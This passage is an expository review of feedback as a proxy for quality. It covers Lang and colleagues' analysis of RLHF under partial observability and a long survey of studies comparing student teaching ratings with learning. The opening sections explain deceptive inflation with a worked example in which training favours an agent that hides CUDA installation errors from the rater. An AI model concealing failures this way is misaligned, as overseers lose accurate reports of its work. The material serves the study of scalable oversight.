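Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF does when part of the work is hidden. In their model, an AI agent carries out a task, and s stands for everything that happens along the way. G(s) is the true value of those events to the rater. The rater sees only some of them, such as a log file, which the model calls o. From the log, the rater forms a belief about what happened, and B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing o. The rater then values the log at

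believed value of o = sum over all possible s of B(s | o) × G(s)

When the rater compares two logs, the Bradley–Terry formula uses these believed values as the scores. With enough comparisons, a reward model can recover the believed values up to a constant, but the labels give it no way to tell them apart from the true values. Training then shifts the agent towards whatever behaviour has the highest average believed value.

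Two kinds of error follow. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the believed value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true value exceeds the believed value, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent with one that behaves in the truly best way, and define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average believed value. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.
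- *Overjustification* means that the agent has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true value. It gives the rater a more accurate picture, but at too high a price.

In one example, an agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. Once the driver is installed, the agent can stop, or it can try to install CUDA and either log or hide any error. The driver alone is worth 1 point and a full installation is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −9 if the agent hides the failure and the rater's penalty for concealment is 5 points.

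A log with a hidden failure looks exactly like a log from an agent that stopped after the driver. Suppose a rater thinks such a log has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden failure. The rater's expected value for it is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9), or −1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three options compare as follows.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Average true value | Average believed value |
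|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −1 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5 |

Logging errors is the best option, but training selects the agent that hides them, because 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5. The rater overestimates that agent by 4 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. A Calculus I teacher who quietly drops the hardest chapter may benefit in the same way if students assume they have covered the whole syllabus.

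With these values, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the rater's suspicion exceeds 50 percent. But suspicious raters can cause overjustification. Suppose suspicion is 60 percent and CUDA installs successfully only 20 percent of the time. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater values the resulting log at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−9), or −5. Trying CUDA and logging any error has an average value of 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (−4), or −1, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the error message proves that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan.

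They prove that these failures are general. If the same events always produce the same log, and the trained agent looks better to raters than the best agent but is actually worse, then training must have caused deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Believed value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. This difference is larger for the trained agent, because its believed value is higher and its true value is lower, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best agent.

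In simulations of two small problems, behaviour switched as predicted, except in four settings of one problem. The raters were formulas, so the results confirm the logic but can't show how often the failures occur with real people.

### When a developer can correct for raters' beliefs

A developer who knew what raters saw, and what they would infer from it, could try to work back from believed values to true ones. Lang and colleagues show that the labels reveal the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best, under these assumptions:

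- Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with one fixed set of values that add up over the steps of the task.
- The developer knows the raters' beliefs for every possible log and has enough comparisons to estimate how often they prefer each log to each other one.
- No change to the values, other than adding a constant, would leave all of the raters' choices the same.

The last assumption fails in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The labels reflect only the average value of those two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward model could fit every label while giving a very high value to success with hidden errors and a low value to ordinary success. Training the agent on that reward model would still teach it to hide errors.

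Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in four simulated settings. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right behaviour in three of them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the labels in that setting also fitted more than one set of values. They prove that when only one set fits, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values.

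Knowing those beliefs is still a severe requirement. Nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it, and two raters may draw different conclusions from the same log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which the rater judges how strongly certain features are present in the AI's behaviour. Its result, also theoretical, is that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, across all observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur.

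Raters' beliefs about the AI's abilities also affect their judgments. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller who prefers the faster of two paths because they wrongly assume the trained agent will behave optimally. If the agent would make mistakes after learning from that preference, the labeller should have chosen the slower path.

Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Training on this rater's choices would favour the truly best behaviour, even if the rater saw nothing of the particular case. They call this unrealistic, but developers could try a modest version by telling raters how often each kind of answer has worked in the past. Developers could also pay for full inspection of a small sample, let raters question the AI about what it did, or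 collect ratings after people have seen a real or simulated outcome.

### Raters with no settled preference

All of these remedies assume that raters know what they want and lack only facts. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people gave almost random answers on some issues when asked the same question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes* because the people giving them have no opinion on the issue. Other people form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" than when it is described as having "10% mortality".

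Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in two datasets of AI ratings. In one, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In the other dataset, a rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

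The team examined 44 cases in which the same person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as preferences formed on the spot. These percentages aren't estimates of how common either is among ratings in general, because the team picked the cases for their inconsistency and classified them partly by judging the content. In the harm dataset, scores for equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of comparisons. Many raters therefore do have stable views, particularly where one answer is clearly better.

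*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people's preferences between texts were stable by secretly swapping their choices. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. Some may have forgotten an unfamiliar text or stopped paying attention, so the figure doesn't show that they had no preference in 91 percent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistencies in their own data, because raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

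Developers' usual statistics may not reveal the problem. Wu also deliberately corrupted labels and found that the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, while the standard measure of accuracy barely moved. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers don't report in their methods sections how much raters agreed.

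Some labels are still useful when preferences are unsettled. If someone prefers answer A three times out of four, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. Random answers also tend to cancel out over many raters. But if most raters lean towards whichever answer comes first or uses more technical wording, averaging will preserve the bias.

Outcomes help much more when the rater lacks information than when the rater has no settled view of what a good result is. A labeller who wants the driver to win, and learns that letters like A usually fail, has a reason to switch to B. No later event will show whether a neutral answer about Kanye West deserved 87 or 54. A researcher could record whether users came back or changed their minds, but would first have to decide which of those results was good, and the rater has no settled view on that either.

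Both problems can affect the same rating. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A patient may not know which advice will work and may be unsure how much comfort to trade for a better chance of recovery. To separate the two problems, a developer could ask all patients the same question twice, giving some no new information in between and showing others what happened to people who followed each piece of advice. If patients in the first group changed their minds, that would suggest their preferences were unsettled. If the second group moved consistently towards the advice that worked, and more than the first group did, the original ratings were probably affected by missing information.

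## Student ratings compared with tests taken soon afterwards

If student ratings track quality at all, they should correlate with scores on an exam at the end of the same course. Researchers have compared the two since the 1940s, and for decades the prevailing view was that they did correlate.

### One course, one exam, many teachers

Suppose a university teaches Calculus I in 20 sections. Each section has its own teacher, but all share a syllabus and a final exam. Students rate their teacher on a questionnaire shortly before the exam. A researcher then computes the correlation between average rating and average exam score across the 20 sections. Researchers call this a *multisection study*. A positive correlation would suggest that students learn more from the teachers they rate highly.

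The shared exam prevents a lenient teacher from inflating a section's results, but students usually choose their sections. Well-prepared students may cluster in one section, and after good marks all term they may rate the teacher generously. Ratings and exam scores will then rise together even if the teacher has added nothing to their learning. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) describes an ideal study in which the university assigns students to sections at random. Universities rarely do this, so the more careful studies adjust exam scores for students' ability or earlier results.

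*Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) combined 41 studies covering 68 multisection courses. The average correlation with achievement was 0.43 for the overall rating of the teacher and 0.47 for the overall rating of the course. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means the higher-rated of two teachers has the higher-scoring section about 64 percent of the time. Cohen called ratings "a valid index of instructional effectiveness", and reviews and handbooks for new professors repeated this conclusion for decades.

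### How the correlation shrank

Cohen gave every course equal weight, whether it had 5 sections or 75. More than a third of the courses had ten or fewer sections. With ten sections, an observed correlation of 0.43 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.83, so a single study of that size provides very little information about the true correlation. Two studies that Bendig published in 1953 each covered five sections of introductory psychology. The correlation was 0.90 in one and −0.80 in the other.

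Chance errors like these would cancel out if every study were published. But a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five sections, and only 0.36 in a study of 30. If journals prefer significant results, and researchers expect positive ones, the small studies that get published will mostly be those that happened to find a very large positive correlation. Uttl and colleagues found this pattern in Cohen's data, where small studies reported much larger correlations than larger studies did. A few of the small studies' correlations were above 0.90, which the team considered impossibly high.

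Cohen's article did not list the size or result of each study, so Uttl and colleagues took the correlations from an appendix to Cohen's 1980 dissertation and the number of sections from the original reports. They estimated how the correlation changes with the size of a study and extrapolated the trend to a study of unlimited size. They also searched for every multisection study published up to January 2016 and found 97 in 51 articles. The results for the overall rating of the teacher were as follows.

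| Studies included | Number | Weighted average correlation | After correction for small studies (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's set | 62 | 0.38 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| All studies found | 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Only those that adjusted for prior ability | 34 | 0.16 | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

Even without the correction for small studies, the team found an average correlation of 0.30 in studies that did not adjust for prior ability and 0.12 in those that did. This difference would be expected if some of the earlier figure came from strong students clustering in certain sections.

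Ratings on more specific questions predicted achievement no better. Feldman reported in 1989 that ratings of a teacher's preparation and organisation correlated with achievement at 0.57. After correction, Uttl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05. Clayson had already reported a weighted average correlation of only 0.13 in 2009, but that calculation included Cohen's whole meta-analysis as one more course with 35 sections.

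Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated professors, which is slightly stronger than their results support. Across all 97 studies, the corrected correlation is small but distinguishable from zero. Among the 34 studies that adjusted for prior ability, the result depends on the correction. Without the correction and two small studies with extreme negative results, the average correlation is 0.20, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.34. The correction relies on the largest studies. Three of the four largest come from a single paper on economics courses, with correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. The fourth, with 82 sections, found 0.21.

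Still, every method the team used to allow for small studies gave a result between −0.06 and 0.08 for those 34 studies. Correcting for measurement error doesn't make the relationship strong either. With the reliabilities used earlier, 0.8 for ratings and 0.4 for the outcome, even the upper limit of 0.07 would correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.12. At that correlation, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the better section about 54 percent of the time, so ratings would be a poor basis for choosing between them.

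How closely ratings track test scores may depend on the kind of exam. In one medical course with 32 sections, the higher-rated sections did better on a practical exam, but ratings had no clear relation to scores on a multiple-choice test. An average across 97 studies can hide differences like that. It also doesn't measure whether the learning lasts, and some of the largest studies have found that students of highly rated teachers do worse in follow-on courses.

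### An outside exam for veterinary students

Many universities don't have enough parallel sections for a multisection study, but they may have an external exam. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, used the Veterinary Educational Assessment, a basic sciences exam that students at Ross University School of Veterinary Medicine take in their fifth semester. They matched each course to the relevant part of the exam, then compared the course's average rating with that cohort's results. The data covered 160 courses and 12 cohorts between 2018 and 2022.

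Ratings tended to be higher in courses with higher grades. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the courses, was 0.35 with the median grade and 0.38 with the share of students who earned an A. Ratings tended to be lower in courses with higher scores on the external exam, with a small but statistically significant rank correlation of −0.18.

Ratings correlated positively with grades but not with scores on the external exam. If the correlation with grades had arisen because good teachers' students learn more, earn better marks and are grateful, ratings should have correlated positively with exam scores too. Gilbert and Gilbert infer that students rated courses favourably when they expected higher grades, without necessarily learning more.

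That is plausible, but the design is weaker than a multisection study because it compares different subjects. Anatomy might be less popular than physiology for reasons unrelated to how well anyone teaches it, and the two parts of the exam might differ in difficulty. The same courses also recur from cohort to cohort, so the 160 courses are not 160 independent observations. The study is good evidence that grades can make ratings look valid when they aren't, but weaker evidence that better ratings go with less learning.

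### What happens when researchers change the teaching

Unlike correlations, experiments can show why ratings don't match learning, because the researcher decides what differs between two classes. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

In the twelfth week of each course, the team randomly split students between two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, instructor A used active learning and instructor B gave a lecture. In the second, on fluids, they swapped methods. Every student experienced both methods and every instructor used both, so the result could not be explained by one group being more cheerful or one instructor more charming.

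The researchers kept the two versions as similar as they could. Students in both received identical handouts of sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems as fluently as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solution. A researcher who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the tests, and the instructors did not see the tests.

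At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. Compared with students in the lecture, students in the active class rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. An average student in the active class would have scored better than about 68 percent of students in the lecture, while reporting less learning than about 71 percent of them. Students also rated the quality of instruction higher in the lectures and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way.

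The experiment covered two classes, two instructors and one university, and students took the tests immediately after each class. Students filling in an end-of-term questionnaire are rating months of teaching, and by then they may have noticed that the hard work helped them learn. Deslauriers and colleagues think students can discover this on their own, and they describe steps an instructor can take early in the term to help them do so.

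Courses outside the experiment show a similar gap in how much students feel they learned. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 percent of students in classrooms with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classrooms with little. The students weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the courses may explain part of the gap.

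A similar experiment in a medical school had a different result. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) randomised 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine and had them switch methods between two sessions, one on hypertension and one on reading electrocardiograms. They adapted the Harvard survey and again kept the test writers away from the teaching materials. Active learning raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and this time it also raised the feeling of learning, by 0.56.

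Several differences could explain this. The Baylor students had already done team-based learning in their first year. Their task was also lighter. They had a minute or two to discuss a multiple-choice question before the instructor explained the answer, while the Harvard students had to work out physics problems. The two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered, but together they show that students don't always dislike the teaching that helps them most.

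The Baylor result also doesn't show that students could tell how much they had learned, because those whose test scores barely rose felt nearly as much improvement as those whose scores rose a good deal. Among students in the upper half of the class by earlier grades, the active session raised the feeling of learning by 0.48 standard deviations and test scores by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the lower half, the gain in test scores was 0.43 standard deviations larger, but the gain in the feeling of learning was only 0.16 larger, a difference that could easily be chance.

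### Ease as a misleading sign of learning

In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make learning feel slower but improve the result. One example is trying to solve a problem before seeing the solution. The student has to recall relevant ideas, choose between them and perhaps get stuck. That effort makes the ideas easier to retrieve later, and getting stuck shows the student what they have not understood, so they know which step to look for in the solution.

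A student who watches an expert solve the same problem faces none of these obstacles. Each step seems obvious, so the student can easily mistake following the solution for being able to produce it. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students initially take the extra effort of active learning as a sign of learning less. Beginners are especially likely to make this mistake, because judging whether you understand mechanics requires some of the same knowledge as doing mechanics.

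If students use ease as a sign of learning, a smoother lecture should raise their ratings even when it teaches them nothing extra. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues tested this in 2013 with two short videos of an instructor explaining the same scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluidly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. People who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they did not learn significantly more.

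Related experiments support the same account. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues concluded that instructor fluency makes students more confident in their learning but doesn't improve it (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*). Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues likewise describe fluency as often misleading students about how much they have learned (*The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*).

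The fluency and physics experiments test different parts of the explanation. A halting lecture is difficult in a way that doesn't help students learn, so changing the delivery changes the ratings but leaves learning roughly the same. Solving problems is also difficult, but it helps students learn, and in the Harvard physics experiment it raised learning while lowering ratings.

Neither result means that the best teachers in a real department will have the worst ratings. A teacher who explains things clearly may earn higher ratings and also teach more. Suppose teachers differ in two unrelated ways: how clear they are, and how much they make students work things out. Each unit of clarity adds a point to both ratings and exam scores. Each unit of demand adds a point to exam scores and takes one off the ratings. Ignoring everything else, the correlation between ratings and scores is

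(C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the variance of clarity across teachers and D is the variance of demand. If the two vary equally, the correlation is zero, even though every student has honestly reported how the course felt. If the standard deviation of clarity is twice that of demand, the correlation is 0.6, and in the reverse case it is −0.6.

This is only an illustration, but it shows how the experiments could fit with a near-zero average in the multisection studies. It also suggests that ratings could be more useful in some departments than in others. They might identify incomprehensible teachers in departments that have them, but could favour the less effective teachers where all are reasonably clear and differ mainly in how hard they make students think.

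### Measuring students' experience

Many defenders of student questionnaires no longer claim that the questionnaires measure learning. The University of Toronto's *A Renewed Validation Study* (2025) examined 967,817 completed surveys from 15 faculties and schools over five years. It proposes that the surveys measure the learning experiences students report, not teaching quality, teaching effectiveness or even student satisfaction.

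Toronto has strong evidence that its forms give consistent scores. The main score averages five questions, which all appear to reflect one underlying factor. Students in the same course differ a lot in their ratings, but averaging 14 to 18 responses gives a reliability of 0.80. Reliability is a moderate 0.72 across repeated offerings of the same course by the same instructor. The average response rate was 40 percent, and small classes often have too few responses for a precise score.

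This defence answers Uttl and colleagues if the form is supposed to record students' experience. An exam is then the wrong criterion, and a correlation of zero with exam scores does not make the form invalid. Students are also best placed to report some parts of that experience, such as whether they could follow the lectures or got useful comments on their work.

The score becomes a problem when a committee uses it to decide whether someone keeps a job. If the committee is rewarding good experiences for their own sake, the university should say so and check how much of the experience the teacher controls. At Toronto, larger courses tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.40. A large class may really be a worse experience, but a lecturer assigned 400 students did not necessarily cause that. In its guidance, the university asks administrators to take course size into account.

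More often, a committee will treat the score as evidence of how well someone teaches, which the University of Toronto says it does not measure. But the university also says its earlier validation study, from 2018, supports using the score as one component in evaluating teaching effectiveness. If the score doesn't measure effectiveness, this use requires separate evidence that it predicts effectiveness. The university acknowledges that it has not connected its analyses to decision-making, and that it has limited data linking the scores to broader measures of students' learning experience.

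Toronto's remedy, not using the scores as the sole source for high-stakes decisions, is sensible, but a score can decide a case even when there is other evidence. Suppose student ratings count for 25 percent of a teaching evaluation, the minimum that Ohio requires, and other evidence counts for the rest. One teacher gets 3.8 out of 5 on the other evidence and 3.9 from students. A colleague gets 3.6 and 4.6. The totals are 3.825 and 3.85, so the colleague ranks higher only because of the student ratings. If reviewers give nearly everyone the same mark on the other evidence, as colleagues who review each other may be inclined to do, the ratings will determine most of the ranking whatever their official weight.

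Using the scores this way can also change how people teach. Deslauriers and colleagues cite evidence that about a third of instructors who try active teaching eventually return to lectures, many because of student complaints. They warn that judging instruction by students' perceptions of learning could promote inferior methods. Gilbert and Gilbert raise a similar concern about teachers lowering their expectations of students. A physics lecturer at Toronto who replaced some lectures with group problem-solving might get lower scores even though the students learned more. The scores might describe the students' experience accurately, but a promotion committee that read only the scores couldn't tell that learning had improved.

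## Student ratings compared with later grades and earnings

A final exam in Calculus I can't measure how much of the material students will be able to use a year later. Four studies have followed students for longer, into required follow-on courses, the next semester or their first years of work. Two found that students of higher-rated teachers did worse later. In the third, the relation was positive or negative depending on whether the analysis adjusted for how demanding the teacher was. The fourth and most recent found a weak positive relation between ratings and later grades, and no relation between ratings and earnings.

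### Random sections at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there can't choose their teachers in required courses or skip the follow-on courses. Even a student who decides on a humanities degree after a miserable term of Calculus I has to take Calculus II and six engineering courses. The later results therefore include students who were put off mathematics by a bad teacher, who would be missing from the data at most universities.

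The registrar's algorithm spreads women evenly across the sections of a course, then places men recruited as athletes, then everyone else. Within each group, the assignment is random. To check this, Carrell and West drew 10,000 simulated sections for each real one and compared the students' entrance scores. They ran two kinds of test, 80 of each. One of the tests of the first kind rejected randomness, as did three of the second, no more than chance would produce.

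Calculus I teachers at the Academy also have little room to inflate marks. They all follow the same syllabus, give the same exams and set no quizzes of their own. One teacher marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on. But teachers see the exam in advance, so they can prepare a class for its particular questions.

Carrell and West estimated two kinds of value-added for each Calculus I teacher, one from results in Calculus I and one from results in the follow-on courses. On both measures, a teacher one standard deviation above average raised results by about 0.05 standard deviations. Carrell and West then ranked the teachers on each measure and on their average rating for how effectively they helped students learn.

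| Comparison across Calculus I teachers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and value-added in Calculus I | 0.36 |
| Ratings and value-added in follow-on courses | −0.31 |
| The two kinds of value-added | −0.68 |

Given these correlations, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the higher value-added about 62 percent of the time in Calculus I, but about 40 percent in the follow-on courses. The teacher who ranked last for follow-on results ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for Calculus I results.

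Carrell and West report the same pattern for six other questions on the form. Ratings on all six were positively related to value-added in Calculus I and negatively related to value-added in follow-on courses, although three of the negative results were significant only at the 10 percent level. On the question about how much students had learned, each extra point went with a value-added estimate 0.59 standard deviations higher for Calculus I and 0.47 standard deviations lower for the follow-on courses.

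Teachers with more than three years at the Academy had lower value-added in Calculus I and higher value-added in later courses, the opposite of the pattern for popular teachers. Carrell and West suggest that newer teachers may stick closely to the material on the exam, while experienced ones cover more and give students a deeper understanding. They also mention a more cynical possibility, that students disappointed by their Calculus I grade worked harder afterwards. In that case, later grades would partly reflect students' reaction to a bad grade and would be a poorer measure of the teaching.

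### Why the correlation of −0.68 is probably too strong

The −0.68 suggests that teachers who do well in their own course do markedly worse by their students in the long run. The statistical model behind it gives much weaker support. It estimates the covariance between the two kinds of value-added directly, at −0.0004, and their variances at 0.0028 and 0.0025. The implied correlation is

−0.0004 / √(0.0028 × 0.0025) ≈ −0.15

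The 95 percent interval for the covariance runs from −0.0051 to 0.0043. Dividing both ends by the same square root gives −1.9 and 1.6, so the interval covers every possible correlation. Carrell and West say the covariance is statistically insignificant, but they still write in their abstract that teachers who excel in the current course harm later achievement.

The larger figure comes from correlating shrunken estimates, which the model has pulled towards the average to allow for noise. When a model handles two outcomes together, shrinkage can do more than make the estimates cautious. Some sections happen to get stronger students, and the same students go on to the follow-on courses, so a strong section raises its teacher's averages in both. In the Academy data, these differences between sections had about nine times the variance of the differences between teachers, and they were almost perfectly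 correlated across the two outcomes.

If a teacher's students do well both in Calculus I and later, the model attributes most of this to a strong section. If they do well in Calculus I but badly later, a strong section can't explain both results, so the model raises the teacher's estimate for Calculus I and lowers the one for later results. It does the reverse for a teacher whose students start badly and then improve. The two estimates therefore tend to move in opposite directions, even if the two kinds of teaching skill are unrelated.

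The paper's variances allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose each teacher has five sections of 20 students, and every student takes nine follow-on courses. If the true correlation were −0.15, the shrunken estimates would correlate at about −0.64. If it were zero, they would still correlate at about −0.45. So this method would produce a correlation of roughly −0.68 even if the true relation were weak.

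The same problem affects the comparison with ratings. If ratings were related only to value-added in Calculus I, and correlated at 0.36 with the shrunken estimates of it, they would correlate at about −0.19 with the shrunken follow-on estimates. The reported correlation of −0.31 is further from zero, but the study had only 91 calculus teachers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This calculation is approximate because the real teachers taught different numbers of sections. Carrell and West also report qualitatively similar value-added results from a second method. Still, the Academy data are better evidence that ratings failed to identify the teachers who helped most in later courses than that ratings identified the wrong ones.

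### Bocconi students and the weather

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, studied Bocconi University in Milan, which teaches economics, management and law. It is a more ordinary university than the Air Force Academy, whose graduates go on to serve as officers. They followed the students who entered in 1998. Bocconi wanted these students to mix, so it assigned them to classes at random, separately for each compulsory course. A student therefore had different classmates in mathematics and private law, which let the researchers separate the effects of individual teachers.

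Every class in a course had the same syllabus and, within a degree programme, the same exam. Unlike the Air Force teachers, Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own students' papers, and a coordinator checked only for large discrepancies. The team therefore judged teachers by how their students did in other compulsory courses, taken in the same term or later. They adjusted these results for students' admission test scores, school grades, gender and family income, and then for features of the class and the teacher, such as class size, lecture times and the teacher's age. They used what remained to measure the teacher's effectiveness in each of 230 classes.

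On average, the gap between the best and worst teacher of a course was 0.23 standard deviations in students' grades in other courses. Braga and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to about 1.4 percent of a graduate's entry wage. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective by this measure were rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the distribution to the 31st percentile. When the team instead measured effectiveness by grades in the teacher's own course, ratings rose with effectiveness, by 0.24 standard deviations.

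Some students may have attended the class of a teacher they preferred without telling the university. To see whether this mattered, the team looked for courses where one class was much more crowded than the others, and repeated the analysis without those courses. The estimates barely changed, although they became less precise. The team also tested whether students work harder after a bad teacher. Adding students' earlier grades to the model gave very similar estimates of effectiveness, so an effort to catch up probably doesn't explain the result at Bocconi.

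The explanation that Braga and colleagues prefer is that students rate how satisfied they are, after counting the effort that a course cost them. In their model, a teacher spends a share m of the course on real teaching and the rest on preparing students for the test. A student of ability a puts in effort e, and then

grade = m × h(e) + (1 − m) × x

satisfaction = grade − e² / (2a)

Here h(e) is the grade a student earns with effort e under real teaching, and x is the grade every student gets from test preparation, regardless of effort.

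Bocconi marks exams out of 30, with 18 as the pass mark. Suppose that x is 20 and h(e) is 10 times the square root of e. If a teacher only prepares students for the test, everyone gets a grade of 20 without effort, so everyone's satisfaction is 20. If a teacher does only real teaching, a student with an ability of 5.4 will choose to work hard enough to get 30. The effort lowers this student's satisfaction by 7.5 points, to 22.5, so the student prefers the real teacher. A student with an ability of 2.76 will get 24, and the effort lowers satisfaction by 6 points, to 18. This student prefers the test preparation, despite getting a better grade and learning more from the real teacher.

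If the model is right, ratings should agree better with effectiveness in classes with more able students, and grades should vary more in the classes of effective teachers. Braga and colleagues found both patterns.

They also tested whether students' ratings respond to things that affect their mood but are unrelated to the teaching. They matched the questionnaires to the weather on the day students filled them in and found that students rated teachers lower on cold and rainy days. A worse lecture on those days shouldn't explain the effect, because students were supposed to judge the whole course and the university required them to complete the form before the day's lecture.

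The weather result is good evidence that students' mood affects their ratings. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because bad weather affects good and bad teachers alike, so it could make ratings noisier but couldn't make effective teachers score worse than ineffective ones. The result about able students bears more directly on whether effective teachers get lower ratings because students dislike effort.

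### Lenient grading at the Naval Academy

A teacher can raise students' grades by teaching them more or by marking generously. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, using US Naval Academy grades from 1997 to 2017. First-year students there can't choose their teachers. They can rank possible timetables in the second semester, but the system doesn't show who teaches each section, and the researchers found little sign that students had sorted themselves by teacher.

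In calculus, chemistry and physics, a coordinator writes the final exam and a committee marks it. Teachers can affect the exam mark only through their teaching, but they have some discretion over the course grade. The team estimated each teacher's effect on students' exam marks and, separately, on their course grades. They then used both estimates to predict students' grades in the next course, comparing students in the same section of that course.

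Teachers who raised exam marks also raised grades in the next course, so these gains were probably real learning and not just good preparation for the test. Among teachers with the same effect on exam marks, the students of those who gave higher course grades did worse later. In the science and mathematics courses, an increase of one standard deviation in this leniency lowered students' grades in the next course by about 0.08 grade points.

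The drop in students' grades in the second course was larger, at about 0.14 grade points, outside science and mathematics, where the second course builds less on the first. If lenient teachers did harm only by leaving gaps in students' knowledge, the drop would probably be larger in science and mathematics. Insler and colleagues think that an easy first course misleads students about how hard the subject is and how much they need to study. The effect was also about 20 percent larger for women, which the team links to earlier research suggesting that women take grades more seriously as information about their ability.

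The effects of lenient and strict teachers lasted into a third semester of calculus. Students who had lenient teachers in both Calculus I and Calculus II got Calculus III grades 0.25 points lower than students who had two average teachers. Those who had two strict teachers got grades 0.32 points higher. The effects of having one lenient and one strict teacher roughly cancelled out, in either order.

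The team took student ratings from RateMyProfessors, a public website where students score their teachers overall and for difficulty. On its own, a higher overall rating predicted lower grades in the next course. When the analysis also included the difficulty rating, a higher overall rating predicted higher grades. Difficulty had about four times as large an effect as the overall rating.

This reversal occurs because the overall and difficulty ratings have a correlation of −0.6, so teachers with high overall ratings tend to be easy. Suppose both ratings are in standard units, and later grades rise by 1 unit for each unit of overall rating and by 4 for each unit of difficulty, with the other rating held fixed. A teacher who scores one unit higher overall will typically score 0.6 units lower on difficulty, so the net change in later grades is 1 − 4 × 0.6, or −1.4. Students can therefore be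 right that a well-liked teacher has something to offer, but a dean who looks only at the overall rating can still pick teachers whose students get lower grades later.

Insler and colleagues also found that students did worst in the next course after popular, easy teachers and best after unpopular, difficult ones. Unpopular, easy teachers also hurt students' later performance, but a dean could identify them from their low overall ratings. Fewer than 2 percent of teachers were in the top quarter for both popularity and difficulty, too few to show whether they helped students.

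These ratings are a weaker source than an official questionnaire. Only 321 of the 686 teachers had a profile on the site, with about 13 ratings each, and students with strong opinions are probably more likely to post. Some may also have taken the next course before posting. But the site includes a difficulty rating, which official forms often lack, and in these data that rating predicted later grades better than the overall score did. If a university started rewarding difficulty, however, the rating might become less useful, because teachers can make a course harder without making it better.

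### Later grades and earnings in Texas

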